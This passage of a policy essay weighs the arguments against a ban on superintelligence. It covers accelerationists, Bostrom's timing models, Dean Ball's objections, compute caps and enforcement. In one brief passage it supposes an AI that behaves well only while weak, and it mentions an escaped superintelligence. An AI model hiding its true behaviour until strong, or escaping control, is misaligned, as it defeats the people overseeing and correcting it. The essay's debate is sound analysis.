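Andreessen was writing seven months after the pause letter and two years before the Superintelligence Statement. He argues that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, but none of these obviously requires superintelligence to prevent. A driverless car, for example, only has to drive better than a person. He therefore has a decent case against slowing AI in general, but gives little reason to think that a ban on superintelligence alone would cause deaths. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* said at the time that he was "fighting a strawman", since most reasonable people like technology.

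The second step also depends on an unstated condition. A year's delay loses exactly a year of benefit only if the launch is equally likely to go well whenever it happens. If an early launch is more likely to kill everyone, delay also reduces that risk, and the reduction has to be weighed against the lost benefit. Andreessen doesn't do this. According to Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, accelerationists generally believe the existential risk is very low or nonexistent, so they see little to weigh against the lost benefit.

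### Progress as destiny

Some accelerationists don't rest their case on saving lives. Guillaume Verdon, who writes as Beff Jezos, is a leading voice of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement whose chief adversaries include the field of AI safety, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, he builds his argument on the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation, which holds that matter with energy flowing through it tends to rearrange itself to capture more of that energy. Verdon sees life and civilisation as products of this process, and he wants people to follow "the will of the universe" towards smarter civilisations that find and use more energy.

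*Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* quotes a passage that calls it "counter-productive" to stay "perpetually anchored to the human form". By that standard, little would be lost if machines replaced people and went on growing.

Even if England is right about matter, Verdon's conclusion doesn't follow. Ageing bodies tend to develop cancer, and nobody takes that as a reason to withhold treatment. If the universe tends towards greater intelligence as reliably as Verdon thinks, a prohibition lasting a few decades on one planet would hardly interrupt that trend.

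Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), published three days after the Superintelligence Statement was launched, has a similar basis. Its writer is among those who believe that creating "our superintelligent mind children" is humanity's "cosmic destiny and duty", and says this prevents him from supporting any ban. He writes, "I say, full speed ahead, and the universe will provide." He also argues, more practically, that the companies ignored the 2023 letter and will ignore this one, that a Western ban would hand the technology to China, rogue states and criminals, and that only a good superintelligence could protect people from a bad one. These arguments concern enforcement and safety, but he objects to the aim itself and would oppose even a ban that every country obeyed.

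### Bostrom's surgery

The most careful version of this objection came from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher the Institute might have expected to be an ally, since his 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make the danger a serious academic subject. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom responds to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by saying that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

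His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, with probability *x*, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when *x* is below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years to a life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

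Bostrom doesn't call a 97 per cent risk acceptable, and told a reader that it could be "highly misleading" to put it that way. The two-choice model leaves out the option that matters most, which is to wait and make the machine safer. His second model adds it. Safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying at the ordinary rate. If *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ the rate after it and *r* the rate at which the risk declines, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

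(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5 per cent. If safety work removes 10 per cent of the risk each year, the formula gives a threshold of about 19 per cent, below which it is best to launch at once. Under this formula, someone who puts the present risk at 5 per cent should not wait. Bostrom calculates a wait of about eight months for a risk of 20 per cent, and more than nine years for 50 per cent. Slow progress can also favour an early launch, because waiting then reduces the risk so little. If research removes only 1 per cent of the risk each year, an immediate launch is best in the model even at a risk of 50 per cent.

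Bostrom then tries other assumptions. Discounting the value of future years by 3 per cent a year lengthens the eight-month wait to 2.6 years. Assuming that life after superintelligence would be much better shortens the waits, but only up to a point, because people who wait still get the benefits if they live long enough. He shows that even an infinitely good outcome justifies an immediate launch only if the risk is below a certain level, which works out at about a third with the 3 per cent discount and the 10 per cent rate of progress.

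Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest once people have a human-level system to study. In one scenario that system is five years away, and research removes 5 per cent of the risk each year until it arrives. The pace then jumps to a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about four months and 25 per cent for the following year, before slowing again. Starting from a risk of 20 per cent, the best pause after the system arrives is about nine months. If people could also choose when to build it, the best choice would be to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. The advice to hurry depends on these rates, which Bostrom assumed rather than measured.

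Another of Bostrom's models includes safety tests. The best plan in that model is to launch when tests go well and wait when they don't, which "does something no fixed delay can do". The Institute similarly replaced its proposed six-month pause with two conditions, but it wants them met before anyone develops the system, while Bostrom would test the finished system.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire, including by becoming a permanent ban, and says the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. Some readers still took it as support for one. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the paper in issue 445 of his newsletter *Import AI* under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) more accurately described it as a mathematical case for "cautious acceleration".

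### What a year's delay has to buy

A simpler sum, offered only as an illustration, makes it easier to see what these results depend on. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.76 per cent. Suppose that superintelligence would end all those deaths at once, and that only people now alive count. A year's delay then costs 0.76 per cent of humanity, whereas extinction costs all of it. The delay breaks even if it cuts the chance of extinction by about 0.76 percentage points, for example from 10 per cent to 9.24. (The exact figure is somewhat lower when the risk is high, because some of the 62 million would have died in the catastrophe anyway.)

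| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk that a year's delay must buy |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence ends all deaths, and only people now alive count | 0.76 points |
| It prevents half of deaths | 0.38 points |
| It prevents a fifth of deaths | 0.15 points |
| It ends all deaths, and ten future people count for each person alive | 0.07 points |
| It ends all deaths, and a thousand future people count for each person alive | 0.0008 points |

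The relevant deaths are those that only superintelligence would prevent. Even if cures took ten years to reach everyone, a year's delay would still add a year of these deaths, because each person would get the cures a year later.

Counting future generations sharply lowers the cut in AI risk needed to justify a year's delay, because extinction would prevent them from ever living, whereas delay only makes them wait. But the required cut can't fall to zero, because people who wait remain exposed to other dangers, such as nuclear war or an engineered plague, that superintelligence might remove. If those dangers carried a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points, however many future people one counted. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the two kinds of risk against each other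 and was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be "a rational gamble for humanity".

Each year of delay also reduces the risk by less than the year before. Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and research removes a tenth of what remains each year. The first year of delay cuts the risk by 2 points, the second by 1.8, the tenth by just under 0.8 and the eleventh by 0.7. If only people now alive count, it is worth waiting ten years but not eleven. If the risk starts at 5 per cent, the first year cuts it by only half a point, so for them no delay is worthwhile.

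Ten years is far longer than the eight months Bostrom gets from the same starting risk and rate of progress. Nearly all of the difference comes from the death rate. Spreading 40 years of remaining life evenly gives a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, more than three times the real figure of 0.76 per cent, because most people are fairly young and will die decades from now. With the real figure in Bostrom's formula, the eight months become about 11 years (a little less in practice, since the people now alive would die faster as they aged). The risk below which launching at once is best falls from 19 per cent to 6 per cent. On these assumptions, anyone who shares Alexander's estimate of the risk, between one in five and one in three, should want to wait roughly a decade or more, even if they care only about people now alive.

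This supports a long pause more than it supports the Institute's prohibition, which has no end date. If the scientific consensus took 40 years to form, a large share of the people now alive would have died by then. Someone who counts only the interests of people now alive should want the prohibition to end once another year of it would do them more harm than good, even if the experts still disagree.

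### Whether narrower tools would be enough

The Institute's main reply is that people needn't wait for the benefits. Aguirre expects controllable, narrower systems such as AlphaFold to deliver most of what people hope to get from superintelligence. If he is right, a delay would postpone only the benefits those tools can't provide. If they could prevent four fifths of the deaths that superintelligence would, a year's delay would have to improve safety by only 0.15 percentage points to be worthwhile. A reader of Bostrom's paper made much the same reply, calling the choice between superintelligence and stagnation "a terribly false dichotomy".

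Bostrom accepts part of this. He says that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because fewer people would die during the wait than in ten years at present death rates. He doubts that such a drop will happen soon, since new medicines have to pass clinical trials and then reach billions of people. Another reader fairly objected that Bostrom models safety research in detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he says it could change the answer considerably. Trials would also slow down cures invented by a superintelligence, unless it could predict their effects well enough to make trials unnecessary.

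Critics answer that nobody knows where a tool becomes an agent. AlphaFold had a precise question, a large public collection of known protein structures to learn from and a clear way to score its answers, but ageing is a much less well-defined problem. A system that worked out why cells deteriorate, chose the next experiment and revised its theory afterwards would be much like a very good scientist. It would be hard to build without combining the autonomy, generality and intelligence that Aguirre wants to keep apart. In a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that the market also favours agents, because a tool that waits for a person to approve each step is slower than an agent that acts for itself, and a system that can choose its own data learns more from it.

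This shows that the boundary is hard to see in advance, but not that most cures lie beyond it. How much it hurts the Institute depends on the proposal. The Superintelligence Statement would ban only superintelligence, and a machine could fall well short of that if it were the best biologist in the world but mediocre at running a company or judging a photograph. *Keep the Future Human* draws the line much lower, at AGI, and leaves less room for an artificial biologist that works without supervision. The reply from tools is therefore a better defence of the Statement than of Aguirre's own plan.

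### Whose lives count, and who decides

Bostrom's results depend on counting only people who are already alive, so even perfect forecasts wouldn't settle the matter. He says he "would not argue that this is the correct stance", and offers it as one element of a more complicated view. His earlier work stressed future generations and found that very long delays could be worth it. One reader reran the timing model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a risk of 20 per cent and 10 per cent progress a year, the wait rose from eight months to 11 years, and they could still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

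Another critic in the same discussion proposed a test case in which everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. Almost any politician would call that a catastrophe, but a model that counts only the lifespans of the living would show no loss. Bostrom answered that governments in practice spend far more on present citizens than on future ones, and may be leaving the future worse off through debt. Both points can be right, because people may care much less about their descendants than about themselves and still care a great deal whether there are any.

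The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the model misrepresents the living as well. Bostrom's calculations imply that older people should generally want an earlier launch, since they have less time to wait. Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead!* that he is 58 and calls acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", and argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. The Institute sets a similar condition, "strong public buy-in".

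Consent also matters to Andreessen's charge of murder. Bostrom's readers disagreed about whether slowing medical progress harms anyone. One said that a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure hasn't harmed the patients who needed it. Another replied that a government that forcibly stops AI companies is more like a gunman who keeps a surgeon from operating. The gunman is the better comparison because a prohibition uses force. But in the case of AI, the surgeon's operation might kill everyone in the hospital, and most of them have not agreed to it. Stopping him would not be murder, though it could be a mistake if the danger is small enough.

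The dispute is therefore partly about probabilities and partly about whose lives count. Evidence could narrow the disagreement about probabilities. If Andreessen came to believe that the risk was 20 per cent and falling each year, his concern for saving lives would give him a reason to wait, and if Aguirre came to believe it was 1 per cent, he would have much less reason to ask others to wait. No experiment can show how much an unborn person matters, or whether machines that outlived humanity would be a worthy replacement for it. Verdon and the Mindplex writer object to the aim of the prohibition for reasons that better forecasts would not change. Bostrom's objection is narrower, because he also wants a pause, but a short one that begins when superintelligence is nearly ready, and he fears that a ban could become permanent.

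## The objection that the demand is too vague and its conditions cannot be met

Bostrom's fear that a ban might never end is partly about the wording of the demand. The Superintelligence Statement makes its demand in 30 words and defines superintelligence in the preamble. To enforce a prohibition, governments would need to know what it covers and when it ends. Many critics doubt that the Statement makes either clear enough, and some of them fear superintelligence as much as the Institute does.

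### The exchange of October 2025

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, criticised the Statement on social media soon after its launch. He called it counterproductive and silly, and argued that any worked-out version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", according to Mowshowitz (2025) in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded a month earlier, he put the chance of something he would call superintelligence within 20 years at 80 per cent or more.

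Ball's main complaint was about the safety condition. He asked how anyone could prove that superintelligence is safe without first building it. If nobody can, a ban that lasts until scientists are satisfied needs an exception for whoever builds the system they will examine. Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* quotes him as predicting a "sanctioned venue and institution" for the work. It would be run by a consortium of governments, which already have armies and police. Ball thought this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

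Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's post and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz, who had signed the Statement, objected that it would not restrict ordinary AI. He added that Krishnan didn't expect even AGI any time soon, in which case a ban on superintelligence should barely affect the industry for years.

Scott Alexander answered Ball that people can declare what they value before they have a plan for achieving it, and that planning is easier once everyone knows how many people share that value. He doubted that a ban would have to take the form Ball described, and asked why even that form would be worse than doing nothing.

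Ball granted that Alexander's comparison with the abolition of slavery made some sense, and said he would have stayed silent if the Statement had read "we shouldn't do this ever". He objected to the idea of waiting until superintelligence was proven safe, because he couldn't see how existing research would continue in the meantime. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of *AI 2027*, who had assumed that the Institute included the condition to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz suspected that Ball would have objected to a permanent ban too, on other grounds.

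Ball's remark is less odd than it sounds. A permanent ban can stand as a moral declaration, and no official has to decide when it ends. If a ban lasts only until certain conditions are met, someone has to judge whether they have been met and needs evidence to do so. Ball thinks that evidence can come only from building at least part of a superintelligent system.

That last step is open to question. Another participant in the exchange replied that governments ban unsafe technologies without centralising power, and that developers can show that a system is safe before they build it. Mowshowitz thought that nobody could ever prove a superintelligence safe, but that people could reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most things. Aguirre has allowed that a very different design might have provable guarantees, and researchers could study such a design on paper and in small versions.

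However, the Institute's own argument makes its condition for ending the ban harder to meet. If an AI might behave well only while it is weak, years of good behaviour by weak systems will not convince a careful scientist that a strong one is safe. A proof that covered systems of every size would solve this problem, but nobody has one. Ball has therefore found a tension between the Institute's account of the danger and its condition for ending the ban, though he hasn't shown that the condition is impossible to meet.

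### What the ban would cover

If a legislature copied the Institute's definition into a statute, a court would have to decide which tasks are cognitive, how many of them a machine could fail at and still outperform people on "essentially all", and how big a lead is significant.

Researchers have had more success in defining AGI. A paper that appeared at about the same time as the Statement, with Tegmark and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio among its authors, uses a well-educated adult as its standard and divides intelligence into ten areas such as reasoning, mathematics and memory. The Marketing AI Institute reported that GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 an estimated 57 per cent, with high marks for knowledge and mathematics and low ones for memory. The paper shows that a measurable definition is possible, but its standard is well short of superintelligence. Uneven scores also pose a problem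 for the Statement, because a machine that surpassed everyone at mathematics, biology and hacking could remain legal if its memory was poor.

Superintelligence can also be defined by the harm it could do. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty to show what the Statement's prohibition could look like in practice. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a long halt. Their treaty defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Some people who oppose a general ban might accept one of this kind. In a separate online discussion, an OpenAI employee who rejected any pause on AI or AGI said they would gladly support an advance ban on dangerous superintelligence.

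The definition describes what people are afraid of, but an inspector can't safely test for it. Scher and colleagues therefore propose a treaty that limits computation instead. It would ban any new training run above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. It would presume that anyone who broke these limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence, so a prosecutor would not have to prove it. They chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. Two models the public could already download in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about four and five times the 10^24 limit, respectively.

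| Version of the ban | What it would stop |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence Statement | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks |
| Aguirre's 2025 essay | Any model that takes more than 10^27 operations |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Any new training run above 10^24 operations |
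| Mowshowitz's reading of the Statement | Any action with a substantial chance of directly bringing superintelligence about |

Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher than the treaty's, and someone could sign the Statement in good faith and still think either cap absurd. Lawmakers can make the ban less vague by setting a numerical cap, but the ban then covers more ordinary AI. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Shapira records that Tegmark tried to avoid this problem in a live debate with Ball by proposing a law that never mentions superintelligence and instead requires developers to meet safety standards.

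Work towards superintelligence is just as hard to separate from other AI research. Developers can use the same chips, data and training methods to build an office assistant or to attempt superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this in their treaty, which restricts research as well as training. Better methods would weaken both their cap on computation and Aguirre's. By the estimate they use, the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut it by a factor of about seven. They hope to spare fields outside AI almost entirely, but concede that the limits must be "somewhat broad within AI". Above the monitoring threshold, developers could use only methods on an approved list.

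One of the Statement's signers argued in a comment on *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that nobody can pursue AGI without also pursuing superintelligence, because an AGI with more hardware, or many copies running in parallel, would already be superintelligent. The signer wanted the Institute to go further and ask for a ban on both. Someone replied that too few people agreed about AGI for that to work yet.

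In October 2025 Mowshowitz could answer that the boundary didn't matter much for the moment, since the loudest opponents thought superintelligence was years away. That answer is less convincing now. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter about being able to pace AI development. According to the letter's text, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, those companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. If they are right, they already do the work a prohibition would have to identify as part of their ordinary business.

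An OpenAI employee, commenting on an online post in which Tegmark invited people to sign the Statement, gave two reasons for not signing: there was no agreed definition of superintelligence, or of working on it as opposed to AI in general, and laws based on so vague a statement would turn out badly. The commenter expected companies or countries to carry on in secret, and thought this would be terrible for safety because safety depends on openness. (The commenter still encouraged colleagues who agreed with the Statement to sign it, and didn't think they would suffer for it at work.) *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI, also warns that prohibition on its own may drive a technology "underground or offshore".

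Even a clear ban could drive people to work in secret, so secrecy is mostly a problem of enforcement. But vagueness adds to the problem, because a company that can't tell whether a project is legal has a reason to keep quiet about it even if it intends to obey the law.

### The comparison with child labour

Tegmark answered these objections by saying that campaigners called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". He thinks experts and legislators can settle the wording once there is political will for a ban. Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice, and that he and Tegmark disagree about what intelligence is.

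The history of child labor law supports Tegmark up to a point, because reformers would have had to wait a long time for a definition that nobody could dispute. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills, four years before England had a national register of births. Inspectors often had no way to check a child's age, so the law accepted a surgeon's certificate that the child looked old enough. The definition was crude and mill owners evaded it, but later laws raised the age and tightened the rules.

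But those reformers could point to a seven-year-old working in a mill. Although people argued about where childhood ended, nobody doubted that a seven-year-old was a child. There is no clear case of superintelligence, and people who disagree about what one would be like, as Ball and Tegmark do, may not be picturing the same thing.

Mistakes are also harder to correct. Parliament could set the age too low in one decade and raise it in the next, and the harm, though terrible, would be limited. If the Institute is right about the danger, lawmakers might never get the chance to lower a threshold for superintelligence that was too high. Lawmakers who believed this would set it very low, as Scher and colleagues did, and the ban would then cover much more than most signers had in mind.

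The comparison also doesn't address Ball's main point. Nobody proposed to lift the ban on child labour once scientists agreed that the practice was safe, so nobody had to decide how to test for that. Tegmark has shown that campaigners may reasonably demand a law before they can draft it, but not that anyone will be able to draft this one well.

### Waiting for scientists to agree

Ending the ban depends on a scientific consensus, which scientists would need some way to reach. In October 2025, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) found many ways to produce evidence on AI policy, a few to summarise it and none to turn it into agreement. The main existing effort, an international report that Bengio led with 96 experts, identifies consensus where it already exists but does not try to create it. Bommasani wanted NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference,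 to take on the task of building consensus. He noted that the United Nations had meanwhile set up a scientific panel on AI, but its function was still unclear.

His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has produced six major assessments since 1988. Governments and organisations nominate experts, who argue in working groups, without voting, until they agree or can describe exactly where they differ. They express any remaining doubt in fixed terms that correspond to stated ranges of probability, and they record dissent.

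A similar panel on superintelligence might well conclude that a safe outcome was "likely". On the climate panel's scale, that word means a probability of at least 66 per cent, which is not reassuring when the remaining outcomes include extinction. The Statement does not define what level of risk would count as safe, what share of scientists would count as broad agreement, or who counts as a scientist. The last definition matters because company researchers know the most about the newest systems but also have the most to gain from approving them.

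Some critics conclude that the conditions are not meant to be met. A reader of Mowshowitz asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met them, and called the Statement an excuse to suppress AI "more or less forever". Supporters of a ban can answer that if experts never agree that superintelligence is safe, people shouldn't build it. This is convincing if the experts disagree because the danger is real. But they might also disagree because nobody has organised a way to reach agreement, or because a few prominent people would never change their minds. The ban would then stay in place after the reason for it had gone.

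In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit on human gene editing set two conditions much like the Institute's. They declared that it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad consensus in society that it was appropriate. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited embryos that became twin girls, work he had kept largely secret. A Chinese court sent him to prison. The organisers of a third summit in 2023 still considered heritable editing unacceptable.

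So a halt with conditions like these can last for years, and most scientists will respect it, even with no end date and no precise definition of consensus. It can also last much longer than people first expect, and someone may break it in private. Biologists could still gather evidence without doing what they had ruled out, because they could edit embryos in the laboratory without starting a pregnancy. AI researchers may not have this advantage, and Ball doubts that anyone could study a superintelligence in a similarly harmless form.

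Scher and colleagues are more open than the Institute about how long this could take, and expect a halt of potentially decades. They suggest ending it only after alignment researchers have solved problems for years and agree on which methods work, and even then only for a cautious project under international monitoring. These conditions are much more exact than "broad scientific consensus", though limiting development to such a project would confirm Ball's prediction about who gets to build superintelligence.

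### Asking the public

One commenter under Tegmark's post would have signed if not for the other condition, "strong public buy-in". The commenter liked the safety condition but objected to making a critical decision by poll or referendum, citing Brexit and long experience of direct democracy in California. The commenter argued that free speech, immigration and free markets all survive because elites defended them against popular instinct. When someone pointed out that the Statement doesn't require a referendum, the commenter agreed, but still thought a vote or a poll was the most likely way to find out what people want.

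The Institute has given that worry some support. In its launch release, Hardin quotes Aguirre as saying that the companies had never asked humanity whether their plans were acceptable and that the Institute had. The Institute had polled adults in the United States, which has about 4 per cent of the world's people. About two thirds of them thought nobody should create superintelligence, at least until it was proven safe and controllable, as the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, reported. The Statement leaves open whether every country's public would have to agree, how large a majority counts as strong, and what would happen if opinion changed after construction had begun.

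The objection is still overstated if it means the public would decide everything. The Institute wants both conditions met, so public support alone could not end the ban. The public would have a veto, which a parliament could exercise on its behalf, as parliaments act for the public in most other matters.

A veto can still block something safe. In a survey the Pew Research Center published in 2015, 88 per cent of the American scientists it asked thought genetically modified food was safe to eat, but only 37 per cent of the public did. Under the Institute's two conditions, that food could not have been sold. People come to accept most technologies by using them, as they did with phones, but they can't use one that nobody may build. Companies that wanted to build it would have to rely on persuasion, so a rule that requires public approval gives them a strong reason to advertise. Kokotajlo remembers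 hearing at OpenAI that the company needed "to sell the public on AGI" or people would be angry and stop it.

### Why leave it vague

Mowshowitz and Alexander think the vagueness is useful because the Statement is meant to create common knowledge, so that people who oppose a rush to superintelligence know about one another. Suppose 100 engineers at an AI company privately want a ban, but each will sign only if ten colleagues do. Nobody signs, and each engineer takes the silence of the other 99 as disagreement. Tegmark has encountered a similar case, an employee of a leading company who told him that only fear for their career kept them from signing. He has since invited such people to send him conditional pledges to sign if five or ten others from their company do. If eleven of the engineers in the example each pledged to sign if ten others did, all eleven could sign at once.

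A vague sentence attracts more signatures because each added detail puts off some supporters. If 80 per cent of supporters accept each of five details, independently of the others, only about a third will accept all five. The rest may want a ban just as much, but they would not sign, and an outsider would take the short list as a sign of weak support.

Signing publicly would also make it harder for the heads of AI companies to keep insisting that cooperation on a slowdown will never happen. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* notes that Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have all insisted on this, while saying they would slow down or would like more time. None of the heads of the leading American AI companies agreed to sign when Tegmark asked them.

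Although the pause letter was precise, it also drew a backlash. Mowshowitz declined to sign it but was glad it existed. He now thinks he was wrong to be glad, because opponents have used it ever since to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI.

The weakness of the defence is that people can infer from a signature only that the signer agreed with the text. In 2023 Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman all signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and their companies went on building more powerful models. The Superintelligence Statement is firmer, since its signatories have at least asked for a prohibition. But a government could not fairly cite their signatures in support of a limit of 10^24 operations, because they have not agreed to one by signing. To that extent, Ball's remark that the worked-out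 versions would be less pleasant to sign is sound.

Even a single sentence can ask for too much. Some campaigners privately circulated a different one-sentence call for a ban on superintelligence among alignment researchers, mostly outside the big companies. Several who agreed with it still refused to sign, and the campaigners published their reasons with replies:

- Some disliked an ambiguous term, wanted their own wording or wanted the sentence to mention their own main concern.
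- Some wouldn't support a permanent ban, or saw no mechanism for lifting this one.
- Some thought that judging policy was outside their expertise, or did not consider themselves experts at all.
- Some did not want the attention, or wanted to save the field's limited political influence until a disaster made people listen.
- Some thought superintelligence too tempting for governments ever to give up.

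The campaigners accepted that a person shouldn't sign a sentence that misstates their views, but thought most of the other reasons for not signing rested on underestimating what a long list of names could do. They answered that no law is permanent, and that any ban can end once scientists agree that it should and enough of the public supports them. The Institute's Statement contains nearly the same two conditions, and Ball thought including them was worse than offering no way to end the ban. The campaigners also admitted that a ban might last too long, as some people think restrictions on nuclear power and new medicines have.

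They didn't report how many people gave each reason, so the list can't show which problem matters most. One reader blamed the method. Scientific bodies usually ask their members what they could support and revise the text until nobody has a major objection, but the campaigners wrote their sentence first and then looked for signatures.

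## The objection that enforcing a ban would be worse than the danger

Even if lawmakers agreed on what superintelligence is and when a ban on it should end, somebody would have to enforce the ban against some of the world's richest companies and perhaps against foreign governments. Critics raise two objections to this remedy, rather than to its aim. Some fear an authority strong enough to stop everyone. Others fear that without one, a ban would stop only the countries that obey it and leave the technology to China.

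### An authority that could stop anyone

The argument from tyranny has five steps:

1. Knowledge of how to build AI spreads easily, and a single project that escaped the ban could defeat it, so the ban has to cover every country.
2. Somebody must therefore be able to inspect any large computing site in the world and shut it down, by force if the owner refuses.
3. If scientists can establish safety only by building part of a superintelligence, the authority decides who may do it.
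4. The authority would then control both the police and the most powerful technology ever made, and would have no rival.
5. Nobody could easily remove such an authority, so a lasting tyranny is likelier than the catastrophe the ban was meant to prevent.

Dean Ball made most of these arguments. The point about approved researchers comes from his written objections to the Superintelligence Statement, and Sriram Krishnan endorsed those objections. Ball made the point about inspection in an interview with Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. He gave the example of someone who sets out to train a freely available model that helps people make a bioweapon. He said the government could be sure of stopping that person only through "massive government intrusion into private life", and that he would rather accept some risk. Vitalik Buterin, one of the Institute's biggest donors, also fears authoritarian results.

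The investor Peter Thiel has made the most sweeping version of the argument. In private lectures in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025, according to press reports, he warned that fear of disaster, including from AI, could lead people to accept a world government that promised peace and safety. He connected that government with the Antichrist. In the reported passages, he named Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as opponents. He did not name the Institute, but his warning would apply to any worldwide ban.

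The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that whoever inspects must also command. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites around the world, but it has no troops and can't close a reactor. When it finds a violation, it reports to the UN Security Council, and governments decide what to do. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles without any authority above them, while each side's inspectors watched the other's work. A treaty on AI could also assign inspection and enforcement to different people.

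Divided enforcement sometimes fails. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. The world has survived that failure, but if the Institute is right, it might not survive one escaped superintelligence. Enforcers need more power to prevent a greater danger, so the Institute's own account of the danger makes the fear of tyranny more reasonable.

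Ball's account of how governments deal with bioweapons is a partial answer to this objection. Officials never have a complete solution, he told Wiblin, only "a series of 95% solutions". Three independent barriers that each stop 95 per cent of attempts would let through one attempt in 8,000. Training a leading model takes a huge number of chips, so for now few people could make an attempt, and inspectors would have no reason to search homes. But the barriers aren't independent if a government shelters the project, because that government can disable all of them at once. Cheaper training methods would also let more people try.

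The argument also has to show that a race to build superintelligence would leave power less concentrated than a ban would. If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage, the first company or government to build one would have no rival either. Ball thinks an AI company worth $50 trillion would be a serious problem, and he first went into AI policy to defend open models, which he thought would spread power more widely. He has some reason to think a race would concentrate power less than a ban, because he expects progress to be gradual and doubts that any one system will suddenly be able to do everything.

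### Tegmark against Ball

Max Tegmark and Ball debated live online in November 2025, with Shapira as host. Tegmark began with the burden of proof, arguing that anyone who rejects the Statement accepts that a company may build superintelligence even if scientists don't agree that people can control it and the public doesn't want it. He said that makers of medicines, cars and aircraft have to satisfy independent experts first, and that the United States had more regulations on sandwiches than on superintelligence.

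Ball replied that a law would ban things people want. He expected that by about 2030 a system would have solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, sped up many sciences and be better at law and programming than anyone alive. He didn't expect it to be dangerous. He thought that in practice officials would allow GPT-6, decide that GPT-7 was too scary and leave further research to a sanctioned group.

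Tegmark then proposed a law that would work like the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses medicines. A company would measure the benefits and harms of its system and submit the figures to experts with no financial stake, who would decide whether to approve the system. The law would name unacceptable harms, such as helping terrorists make bioweapons or overthrowing the government, and the company would choose how to avoid them. He compared this to nuclear power, where a builder has to show before starting work that a meltdown would be expected less than once in 10,000 years.

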